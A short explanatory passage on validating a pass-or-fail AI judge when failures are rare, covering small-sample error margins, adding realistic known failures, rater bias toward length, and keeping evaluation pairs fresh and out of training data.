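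When failures are rare, a random sample contains too few of them to test a pass-or-fail judge well. If 5% of answers deserve to fail, a random set of 200 contains only about ten bad answers. If the judge catches 80% of bad answers, an estimate of that rate from ten examples has a margin of error of about 25 points. The same imbalance weakened the unsupervised truth probes, but here the developer can fix it by adding known failures and reporting J, which does not depend on the proportion of bad answers. The added failures should resemble those that occur in use, since obvious ones would make the judge look better than it is.

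Labelling is the most expensive part, especially for specialised subjects, and the labels can have the same bias as the judge. If the raters also prefer longer answers, a judge that favours length will appear accurate. Including some questions with checkable answers reduces this risk, but only for the subjects they cover. The developer also needs to keep all of these pairs out of the judge's training data. After using the pairs to choose between versions of the judge, the developer needs to write new ones, because the chosen version may have scored well by luck or because of quirks in those pairs.
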